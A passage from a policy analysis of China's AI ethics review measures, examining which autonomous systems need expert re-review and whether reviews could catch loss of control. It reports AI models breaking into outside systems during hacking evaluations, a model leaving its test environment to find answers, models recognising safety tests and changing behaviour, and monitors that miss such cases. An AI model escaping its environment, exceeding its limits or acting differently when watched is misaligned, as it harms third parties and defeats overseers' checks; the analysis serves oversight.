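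Standards of this kind are mostly voluntary, but they gain force when regulators use them in compulsory assessments. China's 2024 standard on generative AI shows how this could work. As Concordia AI describes it, developers check at least 4,000 samples of their training data, and 96 percent must pass. A similar threshold for how reliably an agent obeys a stop command would be a real constraint. The standard mentions deception and self-replication as long-term risks, but it has no concrete measures against them.

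It is also uncertain how soon such tests will be used. Concordia AI notes that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 cover only part of its new benchmark. An earlier CAICT report, summarized in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes another state-led benchmark, which addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. CAICT's priorities also matter for ethics review because the institute is helping to write the standards for reviewers.

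A general AI law could be stronger than either standards or the existing assessments. In 2023 a group of experts led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences drafted a model law with a list of especially risky AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*, anyone researching, developing or providing AI on the list would need a government permit. If the data center agent were on the list, the company would need that permit before starting work and could not leave the decision to its own committee.

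Later proposals address loss of control more directly. In spring 2026 the Academy's scholars called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response throughout the life of a foundation model (a large model that can serve many purposes) to prevent catastrophes that technical loss of control might trigger. Concordia AI reports that the Academy's scholars would extend these duties to agents, and that scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law also want legal rules for extreme risks. A shorter draft from Nanjing University, described in AI Safety in China, would class AI that can make automated decisions as high-risk if it could trigger systemic risk.

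Many legal scholars want such a law. In *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a symposium to which Zhao contributed, the editors wrote that the mainstream academic view had come to favour faster AI legislation, although its goals, structure and rules remained in dispute. Zhang Linghan, who led the expert draft from the China University of Political Science and Law, defends China's small, targeted rules because they can keep pace with the technology, but regards them as a transition to a more comprehensive legal framework.

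The government does not seem to be in a hurry to pass a unified AI law, a conclusion Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* drew from official legislative plans. *AI Safety in China* also reported that two state media articles in April 2026 argued against such a law, partly because it would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. The Straits Times reported that in August a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation, though research is still a long way from a law that could stop a project.

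### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five points, and on most of them evidence could favor one view over the others.

1. Scope. Concordia's hopes depend on a broad reading of the autonomy entry. If the entry covers only systems for obviously dangerous places such as chemical plants, the company with the data center agent has nothing to submit. Zhao's gatekeeper category, or an assessment that depends on a model's capabilities, would then be more useful.
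2. What reviewers test. A committee can decide whether the valve agent is a reasonable project by reading the plan. Finding out whether the agent would evade a shutdown takes experiments. The review is a tool against loss of control only if reviewers ask for such experiments and can understand the results.
3. Legal force. Zhao stresses the softness of the norms behind the review, but the duty to pass expert re-review looks considerably harder. How hard it is depends on what the authorities can do to a developer who ignores it, and on how easily a developer can lawfully avoid it.
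4. Use in practice. A single documented case in which a panel blocked or redesigned an autonomous system would do more for Concordia's view than any amount of careful drafting. A long record of approvals without changes would suggest that Zhao is right about formality.
5. Alternatives. Even a weak rule could be the closest that Chinese law comes to governing uncontrollable AI if the other rules are weaker or apply too late. The security assessment has an established filing system behind it but begins at public release, while a law requiring permits for research is still only a proposal.

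## Which systems count as highly autonomous decision systems

The valve agent probably falls under the autonomy entry, but which other systems do is less clear. Concordia AI's broad reading is hard to confirm because the entry is a single Chinese phrase that the official texts do not explain. Translated literally, the entry covers research and development of automated decision systems that have highly autonomous capabilities, for scenarios with safety, bodily health and similar risks.

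Article 52 of the 2023 Measures defines ethical risk, minimal risk and several administrative terms. Article 33 of the 2026 AI Measures explains only how to count days and which authorities the document refers to. Neither document defines autonomy, an automated decision or a risky scenario.

Provincial guidance and legal commentary do not clarify which systems the national list's entry on highly autonomous decision systems covers. Chongqing's guidance tells committees to check projects against the list. One of its forms has a line for whether a project is on the list, but none for the reasons. 顾, 尤 and colleagues, who commented on the final text in October 2023, reprint the entry without interpreting it. They noticed a similar problem with the "ethically sensitive areas" that trigger the duty to set up a committee, and expected the science ministry to publish guidance or answers to common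 questions. The science and industry ministries can both issue official interpretations, so they could still settle what the entry means.

### Development as well as research

The four life science entries cover 研究 ("research"), while the three AI entries cover 研发, short for "research and development". A company therefore cannot avoid the AI entries by arguing that it is developing a product rather than doing research.

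Chongqing's guidance suggests what might count as development. Its category of AI development seems to include scientific research, technical development and product development, while selling, buying and operating a product belong under supply and use. Under this division, a hospital that buys a finished program to sort its patients is not doing development, but it probably is if it retrains the program on its own patients' records.

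### Decisions about people or decisions of any kind

Article 73 of the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 defines automated decision-making (自动化决策) as using a computer program to analyze or assess a person's habits, interests, finances, health or credit, and making a decision on that basis. A bank's loan-scoring program fits this definition, but a program that steers a car does not, because steering doesn't involve assessing any of these things about a person.

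If this meaning carried over, the autonomy entry would cover little besides medical software. Some evidence supports this reading. The 2026 AI Measures list the Personal Information Protection Law among the laws under which authorities can punish violations. The law firm Zhong Lun, in *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research*, also cites draft rules on personal information audits, under which auditors would check whether the algorithm behind an automated decision had passed an ethics review. But this evidence shows only that some decisions about individuals need ethics review, and other decisions may need it too.

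The arguments against applying the definition to the 2023 Measures are stronger. Article 73 defines the term only for its own law, and the Measures do not list that law among their legal bases. The rest of the entry is also a poor description of a program that scores people, since such a program rarely needs much autonomy or works in a physically dangerous place.

Chinese lawyers and engineers also use the words more loosely. Zhong Lun (2025) describes a self-driving car's choice of whom to protect in an unavoidable crash as a problem of automated decision-making. The government's 2023 guide to its road pilot for connected cars, *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）*, lists an "intelligent decision system" as one part of a self-driving system, between the part that perceives the road and the part that controls the car. 朱 and 刘 (2024), in *自主手术机器人行业研究报告*, describe autonomous surgical robots in the same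 way. The entry probably uses the words in this engineering sense. If so, a supplier that develops only the decision-making part of a car or robot may need re-review too.

The entry lists systems but not models, and this may be deliberate. The entry on public opinion, just above it, lists algorithm models, applications and systems, and both sets of measures elsewhere list algorithms, models and systems separately. The drafters could therefore have named models here if they had wanted to cover a trained model that does nothing until someone connects it to tools. However, the entry on merging human and machine also lists only systems, so the drafters may have been thinking of machines and not of the models inside them.

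A model becomes part of a system once a developer gives it tools, instructions and a program that lets it take one step after another. A company that builds AI agents therefore gains little from the measures' omission of models. The omission matters more for a company that trains a general-purpose model and leaves others to build agents with it. That training may not count as developing a system, even though it creates most of the abilities that could make those agents dangerous.

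### How much autonomy is a high degree

The entry uses both 自动化 ("automated"), which describes a process that runs by itself, and 自主 ("autonomous"), which suggests that a system works out for itself what to do. The two are easy to confuse in English. A smoke detector that closes a fire door is automated but has hardly any autonomy.

English accounts sometimes miss this difference. Geopolitechs refers to "highly autonomous decision-making" in one paragraph and "highly automated decision-making" in another. Zhong Lun's English summary of the list includes automated systems, "particularly those with high autonomy", which implies that less autonomous systems are also covered. In the Chinese text, an automated system must be highly autonomous to be on the list.

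The entry also refers to 能力, "capability", which suggests that what a system can do matters more than what its operator lets it do. Suppose a company builds an agent that can run a power station alone, then assigns an engineer to watch it. The engineer makes the power station safer, but the agent is as capable as before. The company might argue that the engineer's approval is part of the system. That argument is strong if the agent cannot act without approval, but weak if the engineer only watches a screen and can step in.

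Driving automation already has a scale, from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4, it drives without that backup within set limits, such as one district of a city. At Level 5, it can drive anywhere a person could. *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2023) gives the Chinese name for Level 4 as 高度自动驾驶, "highly automated driving". This name shares the word 高度, "highly", with the autonomy entry, but combines it with the word for "automated" rather than "autonomous".

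In July 2025 the science ministry released an ethics guideline for research on driving automation, which was a good opportunity to connect this scale to the re-review list. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation* (2025), the guideline defines the levels and sets different requirements for them. It came from the AI subcommittee of the national ethics commission, which also advises the ministry on ethics review.

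*Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* (Wang, 2025) explains how the guideline assigns responsibility. Up to Level 2, the human driver is responsible. At Levels 3 and 4, grouped as conditional automation, the driver, developer or manufacturer may be liable, depending on the situation. At Level 5, the driving system itself is generally the "primary responsible entity", although a car cannot pay damages. Neither Wang nor Digital Policy Alert mentions expert re-review.

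A committee that used the driving scale would still have to decide where high autonomy begins. If it chose Level 5, the entry would cover almost no cars on the road, because no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. Level 3 would follow the guideline's grouping, but a Level 3 car needs a person ready to take the wheel, so it is hard to call it highly autonomous. Level 4 is the most sensible starting point. A system could then count as highly autonomous even if its task is narrow, since a taxi limited to one district still drives there without help.

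The scale is less useful for AI agents, because one agent's steps can fall at different levels. For example, an agent might write a program without help, ask permission before installing it and then run it unsupervised for a week.

### What makes a setting risky

In the part of the entry about settings, the character 等 follows the words for safety and bodily health risks. It usually means "and so on" but can also simply close a list. CSET's translation of the entry and Geopolitechs' version of the 2026 list both omit it, so English readers see only two kinds of risk. CSET does translate the same character as "etc." in the first entry on the 2023 list.

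The list of risks is probably open, because it ends with 等 ("and so on"). The entry on brain implants, which names neurological and mental illness, and the entry on public opinion both omit the character, which suggests that the drafters used it deliberately. If so, a committee could include similar dangers, such as a citywide power cut or a chemical spill that harms only wildlife. It could not include every kind of harm, because naming two risks would then serve no purpose.

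The word for safety, 安全, may widen the entry further, because it also means security. The 2023 Measures use it for national security and data security as well as for the safety of research participants. Since the autonomy entry names bodily health separately, 安全 presumably covers something more, though perhaps only the safety of buildings and equipment. If it also includes the security of computer networks, an agent that can break into a bank's servers poses a kind of risk the entry covers, even if nobody gets hurt. The main objection to this broader reading is that the Measures use longer terms for particular kinds of security, such as 数据安全 for data security, while the autonomy entry uses 安全 alone.

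The word 面向, roughly "aimed at", narrows the entry further. A system counts only if it is aimed at a risky setting, and its developer normally decides what it is aimed at. Similarly, under the 2026 AI Measures, companies applying for review describe the expected fields of use and assess the risks of the expected applications.

The August 2025 draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), would also have required companies to assess the risks of misuse and abuse. The final text dropped those words. Although they concerned the application, not the list, they would have made a company write down what its agent could do outside the planned setting. Its committee would then have found it harder to consider only that setting.

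The purpose of the list supports a wider reading. Article 25 of the 2023 Measures reserves the list for emerging activities that may create major ethical risks, which is a reason to include new kinds of AI agents and to leave out mature automation such as an elevator controller.

Zhong Lun gives three sets of criteria for what belongs on the list, including how well people understand the technology, how controllable it is, how severe the harm could be and the developer's intended setting. These criteria do not appear in the 2023 Measures, and the firm cites no source for them. If they reflect the ministry's thinking, controllability was among the reasons for listing an activity, even though it does not appear in the autonomy entry.

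### The same wording since 2023

The autonomy entry has changed little, if at all, since the first draft. It is identical in CSET's English translations of the April 2023 draft (also available as AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)* (2023)), the final text, and the August 2025 draft. The Chinese wording in the 2026 list is also the same as in 2023. The translations don't show whether the two drafts contained 等, because CSET omits the character from this entry even where the Chinese has it.

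The text around the entry changed more than the entry itself. The April 2023 draft called the listed activities "high-risk", but the final version does not. Under the draft, the list was to be adjusted in line with developments in science and technology. The final version instead allows adjustments according to the needs of the work, and the 2025 and 2026 lists kept this looser condition. Officials can still update the list whenever the technology changes, but the text no longer gives technological change as the reason for updating it.

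When the science ministry published its first draft, AI agents built on language models were mostly experiments. By the spring of 2026, companies were selling them for everyday work. Yet the list in the 2026 AI Measures mentions neither agents nor general-purpose models. The drafters may have thought that the existing words already covered agents, or that ordinary agents did not belong on the list, and the wording is compatible with both explanations.

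### Five test cases

Under a narrow reading, a system would count only if its developer intended it to run in a physically dangerous setting without a person in charge. A broad reading would include any system that can carry out its task by itself and could foreseeably endanger safety, health or computer security. The company's own committee decides which reading to apply, so the narrow one will probably prevail wherever the text allows both.

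| System | On the list if read narrowly? | On the list if read broadly? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi software | Yes | Yes | Whether the car needs a person to take over |
| Surgical robot that stitches by itself | Probably not | Yes | Whether autonomy in one step of an operation is enough |
| Hospital triage system | Only if no nurse confirms its decisions | Yes, if nurses rarely overrule it | Who really makes the decision |
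| General-purpose coding agent with internet access | No | Yes | Whether the planned use or the possible harm counts |
| Model used only inside an AI laboratory | No | Perhaps | Whether the system itself can be the source of the risk |

Robotaxi software is the easiest system to classify as highly autonomous, because it makes decisions in traffic without a driver and its mistakes can kill passengers and pedestrians. Only the definition in the Personal Information Protection Law would exclude it, and that definition probably does not apply. Level 2 driver assistance is not on the list, because the human driver remains in charge.

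According to 段, 王 and colleagues, the road pilot admits Level 3 and Level 4 cars but requires a safety operator in the driver's seat while they are on the road. The operator is a precaution during testing, and a company testing a taxi this way is developing one that will not need an operator. Re-review also has to come before development, so a committee should assess the finished system the company has planned, although the company could argue that its taxi is not highly autonomous while an operator is present. Separate vehicle approvals might make re-review unnecessary, but that depends on the exemptions, not on the meaning of the entry.

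It is harder to say when re-review becomes necessary if a company improves its driver assistance gradually. The same team might move from Level 2 to Level 4 over several years without starting a new project. The committee would have to notice that one of the updates had shifted the driving from the person to the software.

A surgical robot clearly poses a danger to health, so whether the entry covers it depends on how much it does alone. If a surgeon steers every movement of the instruments, the robot is not making decisions in any important sense, and the entry does not apply. Wang's *AI Progress to Make Surgical Robots a Bigger Presence in Hospitals* (2025) reports that robots take part in more than two million operations a year and quotes Dou Qi of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, who thinks there is room to raise their level of autonomy.

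朱 and 刘 report that autonomous surgical robots mainly take on simple, repetitive parts of an operation, such as stitching. A robot like this might choose where to place each stitch while the surgeon stands by. A narrow reading would treat it as a sophisticated tool because the surgeon is still in charge of the operation, while a broad reading would count it as highly autonomous because it decides where the needle goes. The comparison with Level 4 driving supports the broad reading, because a car can also be highly automated within narrow limits. A useful question for a committee is whether the surgeon could react in time to stop a bad stitch.

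A triage system sorts patients by how urgently they need care. It is the only one of the five cases that fits the definition in the Personal Information Protection Law, because it assesses people's health and ranks them. A heart attack patient placed at the back of the queue could die, so the setting is risky enough on either reading.

Whether a system counts as highly autonomous depends on who makes the decision. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, a Chinese engineering paper covering fields such as medicine and driving, distinguishes decisions led by people, decisions led by machines and decisions they make together. If a triage system suggests a ranking and a nurse examines each patient before deciding, people lead and the entry for highly autonomous decision systems should not apply. If the system assigns patients to queues without a nurse's review, the machine leads.

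Many hospitals would want something in between, with a nurse who confirms each ranking on a screen. If the nurse has ten seconds per patient and changes one ranking in a thousand, the system is in practice making the decisions, even though the nurse formally confirms them. A committee could learn this from a trial run, but a developer that applies before starting work will not have these figures. Even a triage system without a nurse is arguably not highly autonomous if it only adds up points for age, pulse and blood pressure, because it is then automated in the same way as the fire door. The case for calling a system autonomous is much stronger if it asks patients its own questions, orders tests and revises its ranking.

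A general-purpose coding agent is plainly autonomous, but its setting is harder to classify. Given a task and internet access, it can write a program, run it, search for the cause of an error and try again without asking anyone. Its developer built it for software work in general, which is not a dangerous setting in the ordinary sense. On a narrow reading, the company's committee can conclude from this that the agent does not count as a highly autonomous decision system.

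To adopt the broad reading, the committee would have to accept that 安全 includes computer security, or that 等 brings it in as a similar risk. It would also have to treat a system as aimed at any setting it can foreseeably reach, which for an agent on the internet is a great many. Both steps are defensible, but the second is harder to defend now that misuse and abuse have been removed from the 2026 text. Leaving the agent off the list would probably be the more natural reading of the words.

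If a hospital supplier adapts the agent to maintain ventilator software, the supplier may need re-review, because its version is for a setting where people's health is at risk. The original developer may need none, even though it built nearly all of the agent's abilities and could change them far more easily. The developer could even strengthen its case that it needs none by stating in the plan that nobody should use the agent in dangerous settings.

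The last case is a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, to design experiments, write training code and help build the next model. The entry applies to development, not release, so it doesn't matter that the model has no outside users. The company also gains little from the entry's omission of models, because a model that can start training runs and read the results is part of a system.

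The setting is a much bigger obstacle to putting the laboratory model on the list. The entry refers to scenarios in which risks exist, which most naturally means that the place where the system will work is itself dangerous. Roads, operating rooms and emergency wards are dangerous with or without AI, whereas a room full of computers would become dangerous only because of the AI system. To include the model, a committee would have to count the chance that it escapes its developers' control as a safety risk of the setting. The wording does not rule out this reading, and the purpose of the list gives it some support, but few committees would adopt it without official encouragement.

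The autonomy entry therefore clearly covers the taxi. Its coverage is least certain for the laboratory model, which is the system that people worried about loss of control would most want reviewed. A separate entry for AI systems that carry out AI research, in any setting, would remove most of that doubt.

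## Whether the review would detect a system that escapes human control

If the company with the laboratory model submits it for both reviews out of caution, the reviewers have to judge whether the model might escape its developers' control.

### What reviewers must examine

Article 15 of the 2023 Measures sets the criteria for the first review. In projects that involve algorithms, the design, implementation and use of algorithms, models and systems must respect fairness, justice, transparency, reliability and controllability. The plans for assessing risks and responding to emergencies must also be reasonable.

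The 2023 Measures do not define controllability (可控), and the word has several meanings in Chinese AI policy. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion of President Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, mentions political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology as meanings. A committee using the last meaning could call the laboratory model controllable because it runs on Chinese chips.

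The 2026 AI Measures leave much less room for this. Under their Article 15, reviewers have to check:

- whether models and systems are robust enough to cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference
- whether users can control, guide and intervene in their basic operation
- whether the developer has plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies
- whether logs record enough about each stage to trace a problem to its source

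For the laboratory model, an open environment could be the internet, an extreme situation could be a task with no permitted solution, and interference could be a web page with hidden instructions for AI agents. The committee would want to know that researchers can interrupt the model, that someone watches it while it works, and that the logs record what it did.

According to Geopolitechs, the criteria are broadly similar to Western principles but emphasize controllability more and are more engineering-oriented. This counts against Zhao's view that the review is a moral judgment.

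Neither document names loss of control, but reviewers could read it into the criteria. *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), a study by the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research institute under the industry ministry, lists loss of control and discrimination among five ethical risks of AI. Xi also referred to loss of control explicitly in his July speech, which DigiChina regards as new. But reviewers may focus on other risks. Xinhua's report on the launch of the ministry's pilot gave algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of ethical risks that had become more prominent.

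### What the expert panel judges

Under Article 29 of the 2023 Measures, the outside panel checks whether the committee's opinion complies with the law and ethical requirements, and whether the opinion assesses the risks and safety measures fully and reasonably. The panel must also consider the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science and technology, so it could accept a risky project partly because China is behind in the field.

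No article requires the panel to test the system or grants it access. The panel may examine anything else it considers necessary, and the authority may ask the company for more documents. A determined panel could demand test results and refuse to agree until it received them. But a panel would also meet the requirements if it read the committee's opinion, asked a few questions and found the opinion reasonable.

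Two reviews by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, illustrate how access affects a review. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight", Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from a written report by the American AI company Anthropic. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company also shared extensive non-public data. In the second review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An expert panel that sees only the application would find it harder to dispute a developer's reading of its own tests than one with such data.

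The panel's experts may also meet before the laboratory model exists, because approval must come before the work starts. They could ask for tests of an earlier model, or check that the company has planned good tests for the new one.

### What an assessment of loss of control needs

To assess the laboratory model for loss of control, evaluators would test what it can do and how it behaves when it has a chance to avoid oversight. The company would also need limits on the model during training and internal use, and thresholds at which it would stop. The measures cover only some of these steps.

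| Part of the assessment | In the measures? | Closest requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and a way to intervene | Present | Article 15 of the 2026 AI Measures |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Implied | The company describes its test methods |
| Tests of obedience when the model could avoid oversight | Absent | Users must be able to intervene |
| Limits during training and internal use | Implied | The company plans how to prevent and control risks |
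| Thresholds for stopping | Absent | The committee can suspend a project "when necessary" |

A test of dangerous capabilities measures whether a model has the skills it would need to escape. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test of the skills a model needs to copy itself. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were good at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to those machines. Models have improved a great deal since then. Even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in practice, or that it would try.

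The test methods in the company's application could include a test of whether the system can escape human control, or cover only the model's accuracy. The committee can ask for more, since Article 15 of the 2023 Measures lets it review anything it considers necessary. The 2026 AI Measures also promote testing services, but companies don't have to use them.

The second kind of test examines how a model uses its skills. Researchers might give the laboratory model a job that it could finish faster by switching off a monitor, then see whether it leaves the monitor on. The criterion about users is related but weaker, because a committee can confirm that the researchers have a stop button without learning whether the model would work around it. The Singapore Consensus treats the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a separate research area from the general evaluation of AI systems.

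The measures should be strongest at limiting a system during training and internal use, because they apply before a product exists. Before training begins, the committee approves the company's plan for controlling risks. It could require that the model have no internet access, that it be unable to change its own training code, or that a person approve every large experiment. But the measures mention none of these limits, so a committee that didn't think of them could approve a plan without them.

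AI companies' own safety policies commonly include thresholds for stopping. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older comparison of three policies, found that all three set conditions for halting development if the company could not manage the risks. They also called for tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities, typically during training and both before and after release. Chinese researchers use thresholds too. In the series of Chinese risk assessments that includes *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a yellow line serves as an early warning and a red line as a reason to suspend development or release.

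An ethics committee can suspend a project whenever it thinks this necessary, even without a set threshold. But a limit is much easier to agree on before anyone knows the test result, because a company that has spent heavily on training will argue hard that the result is not serious enough to justify suspension. The company policies are an imperfect model, since the companies can revise them.

### What follow-up reviews could add

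The best reply to these criticisms is that review continues after approval. The committee reexamines a listed project every six months, and the project goes back to the panel if there is a major change in risk.

Suppose a test four months into training shows that the laboratory model can copy itself to another machine. The project leader would have to tell the committee, which would weigh the risks and benefits again and could suspend the training. If the change was major, the expert panel would have to review the project again, this time with a model and test results to examine. This answers the objection that the experts meet too early.

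A good committee could supply the missing thresholds by asking the company to include monthly capability tests in its plan, along with a promise to stop if the model reached a certain score. If the company continued after the model reached that score, it would be going beyond what the committee had approved, which Article 47 of the 2023 Measures treats as a violation.

All of this depends on someone noticing the change. A company that doesn't test for self-replication has nothing to report when its model becomes capable of it. Six months is also a long time for a project of this kind, since the company might finish training the model and start using it throughout the laboratory before the first follow-up review.

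### The incidents at Anthropic

An incident that Anthropic discovered in 2026 illustrates what the criteria might have achieved. Several of its models had broken into the systems of outside organizations during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments online.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents in July, after a search of about 141,000 test runs. The company later found a fourth, from January. Nobody at Anthropic or at the partner that built the tests had noticed the open connection, and two of the affected organizations had not noticed the intrusions.

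At first, Anthropic thought the cases were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) is more critical of the models. It found that they tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and that they took harmful actions while narrowly pursuing their task. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done and no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise.

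The cases were not a full loss of control, because the models did not resist their operators, who could presumably have ended the runs if they had known what was happening. But the operators did not know, and the models caused real harm outside the limits people had meant to set.

If a Chinese company had planned the same tests, its committee could have applied the criteria of the 2026 AI Measures. The question about users' control would not have helped much, because the company could truthfully have answered that its engineers could stop any run. Logs would not have provided a warning beforehand either, although they were essential afterward. Anthropic had the records of the January case for months before anyone recognized what had happened.

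Robustness is the criterion closest to what the models did wrong. A robust model should behave acceptably even if its surroundings differ from what its instructions describe. But a committee would have needed a suitable test to check this, and Anthropic did not have one. Its checks before release had not revealed any sign of misbehavior this serious. The company had never tried a hacking exercise with conflicting evidence about whether it was real and no solution within the permitted limits. Seven committee members who knew the model less well would probably not have thought of such a test.

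The criterion on monitoring and emergency plans would have been the most useful, because it gives a committee a reason to ask what would happen if the test environment turned out not to be sealed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment itself. The committee's question would have exposed that reliance before the first run. If the committee had asked only whether the models would have internet access, the company would have answered no in good faith.

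Live monitoring could also have limited the damage, since the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. But the committee would have to ask how well the monitor works. When Anthropic tried several monitors on the first three incidents, the ones built to block escapes from a test environment worked reliably. Others, which look for sabotage and reckless behavior after a run, would have missed the most serious case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated and to conclude that no one was being harmed.

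Anthropic's new precautions would make a good checklist for a committee that reviews similar work. The company now wants evaluators to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation and to confirm that the task has a solution. It also wants the model to be instructed not to use the internet, whereas previously the model was told that it had no access. In the company's own evaluations, a monitor blocks suspicious actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

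### Who can intervene

The criteria concern people's ability to intervene, so reviewers do not have to decide whether a system has a mind or goals. This is sensible, because such questions are hard even for the developer. In July, Anthropic said its models had believed that real systems were part of a simulation. By September, it thought it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models wrote. A committee could have asked for a live monitor without deciding what the models believed.

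The same approach covers very simple systems. If a programming error makes the valve agent repeatedly open the wrong valve and the operators can't override it, they have lost control of it, even though the agent doesn't want anything.

The approach misses a system's tendencies, which affect how it will behave when nobody intervenes. After the incidents, Anthropic tested several models in 150 runs of a simulated version of the hacking exercise. The model behind the most serious incident took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 percent. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the models, and the models generally treated the situation as fake in some way. But the difference between the older model and the newer two is large, and a committee that asked only whether users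 can intervene would have reached the same answer for all three.

People may also be able to intervene but rarely do, like the nurse who confirms nearly all of a triage system's rankings. To learn whether the laboratory's researchers are really in charge, a committee would have to check how often they refuse an experiment the model proposes.

### What tests of Chinese models have found

Chinese models have begun to show similar problems. In August, for example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got out of its test environment. According to The Next Web (2026), a misconfiguration had again left internet access open, and the model went online to find the answers instead of solving the task. The Star's *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* (2026) adds that it did not try to break into other companies' websites. The case is therefore much milder than Anthropic's, but a committee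 could have raised the problem by asking the same question about an unsealed test environment.

Chinese developers disagree about how urgent such risks are. Thorbecke (2026), *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that a recent paper from the AI company DeepSeek, co-written by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents can behave in "untrustworthy" ways. But Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the risks that American companies were debating. Kimi K3's behavior suggests that Chinese AI already poses some of them.

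Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors the risks of advanced models from China and the United States. In an early round of results, it reported that the highest risk index for loss of control had risen by 50 percent in a year, more than the indices for cyberattacks, biology or chemistry. In May 2026, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so a change of method may explain part of the increase.

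These results cover models from both countries and do not show that Chinese models are more likely to escape control. Low risk indices are only mildly reassuring. Anthropic's Claude models consistently had them in the early round, but later Claude models broke into outside systems during tests.

The companies' practices are a more direct reason for concern. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by an American nonprofit in July, gave the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek an F for risk assessment, while the three highest-rated American companies each got a C+. All three Chinese companies also got an F for existential safety, a category in which no company scored above a D+. A low grade may partly reflect how little a company publishes. But if a developer does not test for loss of control, its ethics committee will have no results to examine unless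 the committee insists on new tests.

Even good test results could mislead the committee. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports Neo Research's finding that Chinese models recognize safety tests and adjust their behavior. The laboratory model might therefore obey every stop command during a test but ignore one during ordinary work. At the six-month follow-up, the committee should ask for logs of the model's daily use as well as its test scores.

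## How binding the duty is: legal rank, exemptions and penalties

A committee can ask for those logs, but the company might ignore the request or start work without applying for review. The state's options would then depend on the legal rank of the 2023 Measures, the penalties in other laws, and whether the project needed expert re-review, since both sets of measures contain exemptions.

### A document that cannot create a fine

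Laws passed by China's national legislature rank above the State Council's regulations, which rank above the rules of individual ministries. Normative documents rank below all of these. The 2023 Measures appear to be a normative document. A minister issues ministry rules by signing an order, whereas the science ministry and its partners sent out the 2023 Measures with a notice. The source address in CSET's translation also points to the normative documents section of the ministry's website. The name does not settle their rank, because ministries also call many of their rules "measures" (办法). The 2026 AI Measures have the same kind of document number as the 2023 Measures, so they probably have the same rank.

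The State Council's General Office (2018), in *关于加强行政规范性文件制定和监督管理工作的通知*, defines a normative document as a published document that affects people's rights and duties, is generally binding and applies repeatedly over a period. But the office forbids agencies to use such a document to create a license, a penalty or a coercive measure, or to add unlawfully to anyone's duties.

These limits respond to a long history of abuse. The Regulatory Review's *China's Central Government Seeks to Rein in Regulatory Documents* reports that regulatory documents number in the millions by conservative estimates, and that agencies did not have to follow the more transparent procedures for binding rules. The criticism about transparency applies less to the 2023 Measures, since the science ministry published a draft for comment.

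The ban on penalties also appears in a law, the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021). It sets out which penalties each kind of source can create:

| Source | Penalties it can create |
|---|---|
| Law | Any, including detention |
| State Council regulation | Any that do not restrict personal freedom |
| Local regulation | As above, except revoking a business license |
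| Ministry or local government rules | Warnings, circulated criticism and limited fines, if no law or State Council regulation covers the violation |
| Normative document | None |

The 2023 Measures therefore cannot create a fine, or even a formal warning, for a company that skips expert re-review. Reissuing them as ministry rules would have limited effect, because where a law already sets penalties for a violation, ministry rules can only fill in details within that law's limits. A large new fine would probably require the legislature or the State Council to act.

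### The law behind the duty

Under the State Council's *关于修改〈规章制定程序条例〉的决定* (2017), ministry rules cannot add to companies' duties without a basis in a law or an act of the State Council. This limit applies at least as strictly to normative documents. The 2023 Measures cite the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, whose current version took effect in January 2022.

Article 103 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021), in China Daily's English version, requires universities, research institutions and companies to "carry out ethics review of scientific and technological activities". They must set up a review mechanism in line with state provisions, which leaves the details to documents such as the 2023 Measures. The national legislature therefore created the duty to conduct the first review, even if the standards reviewers apply are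 as soft as Zhao argues.

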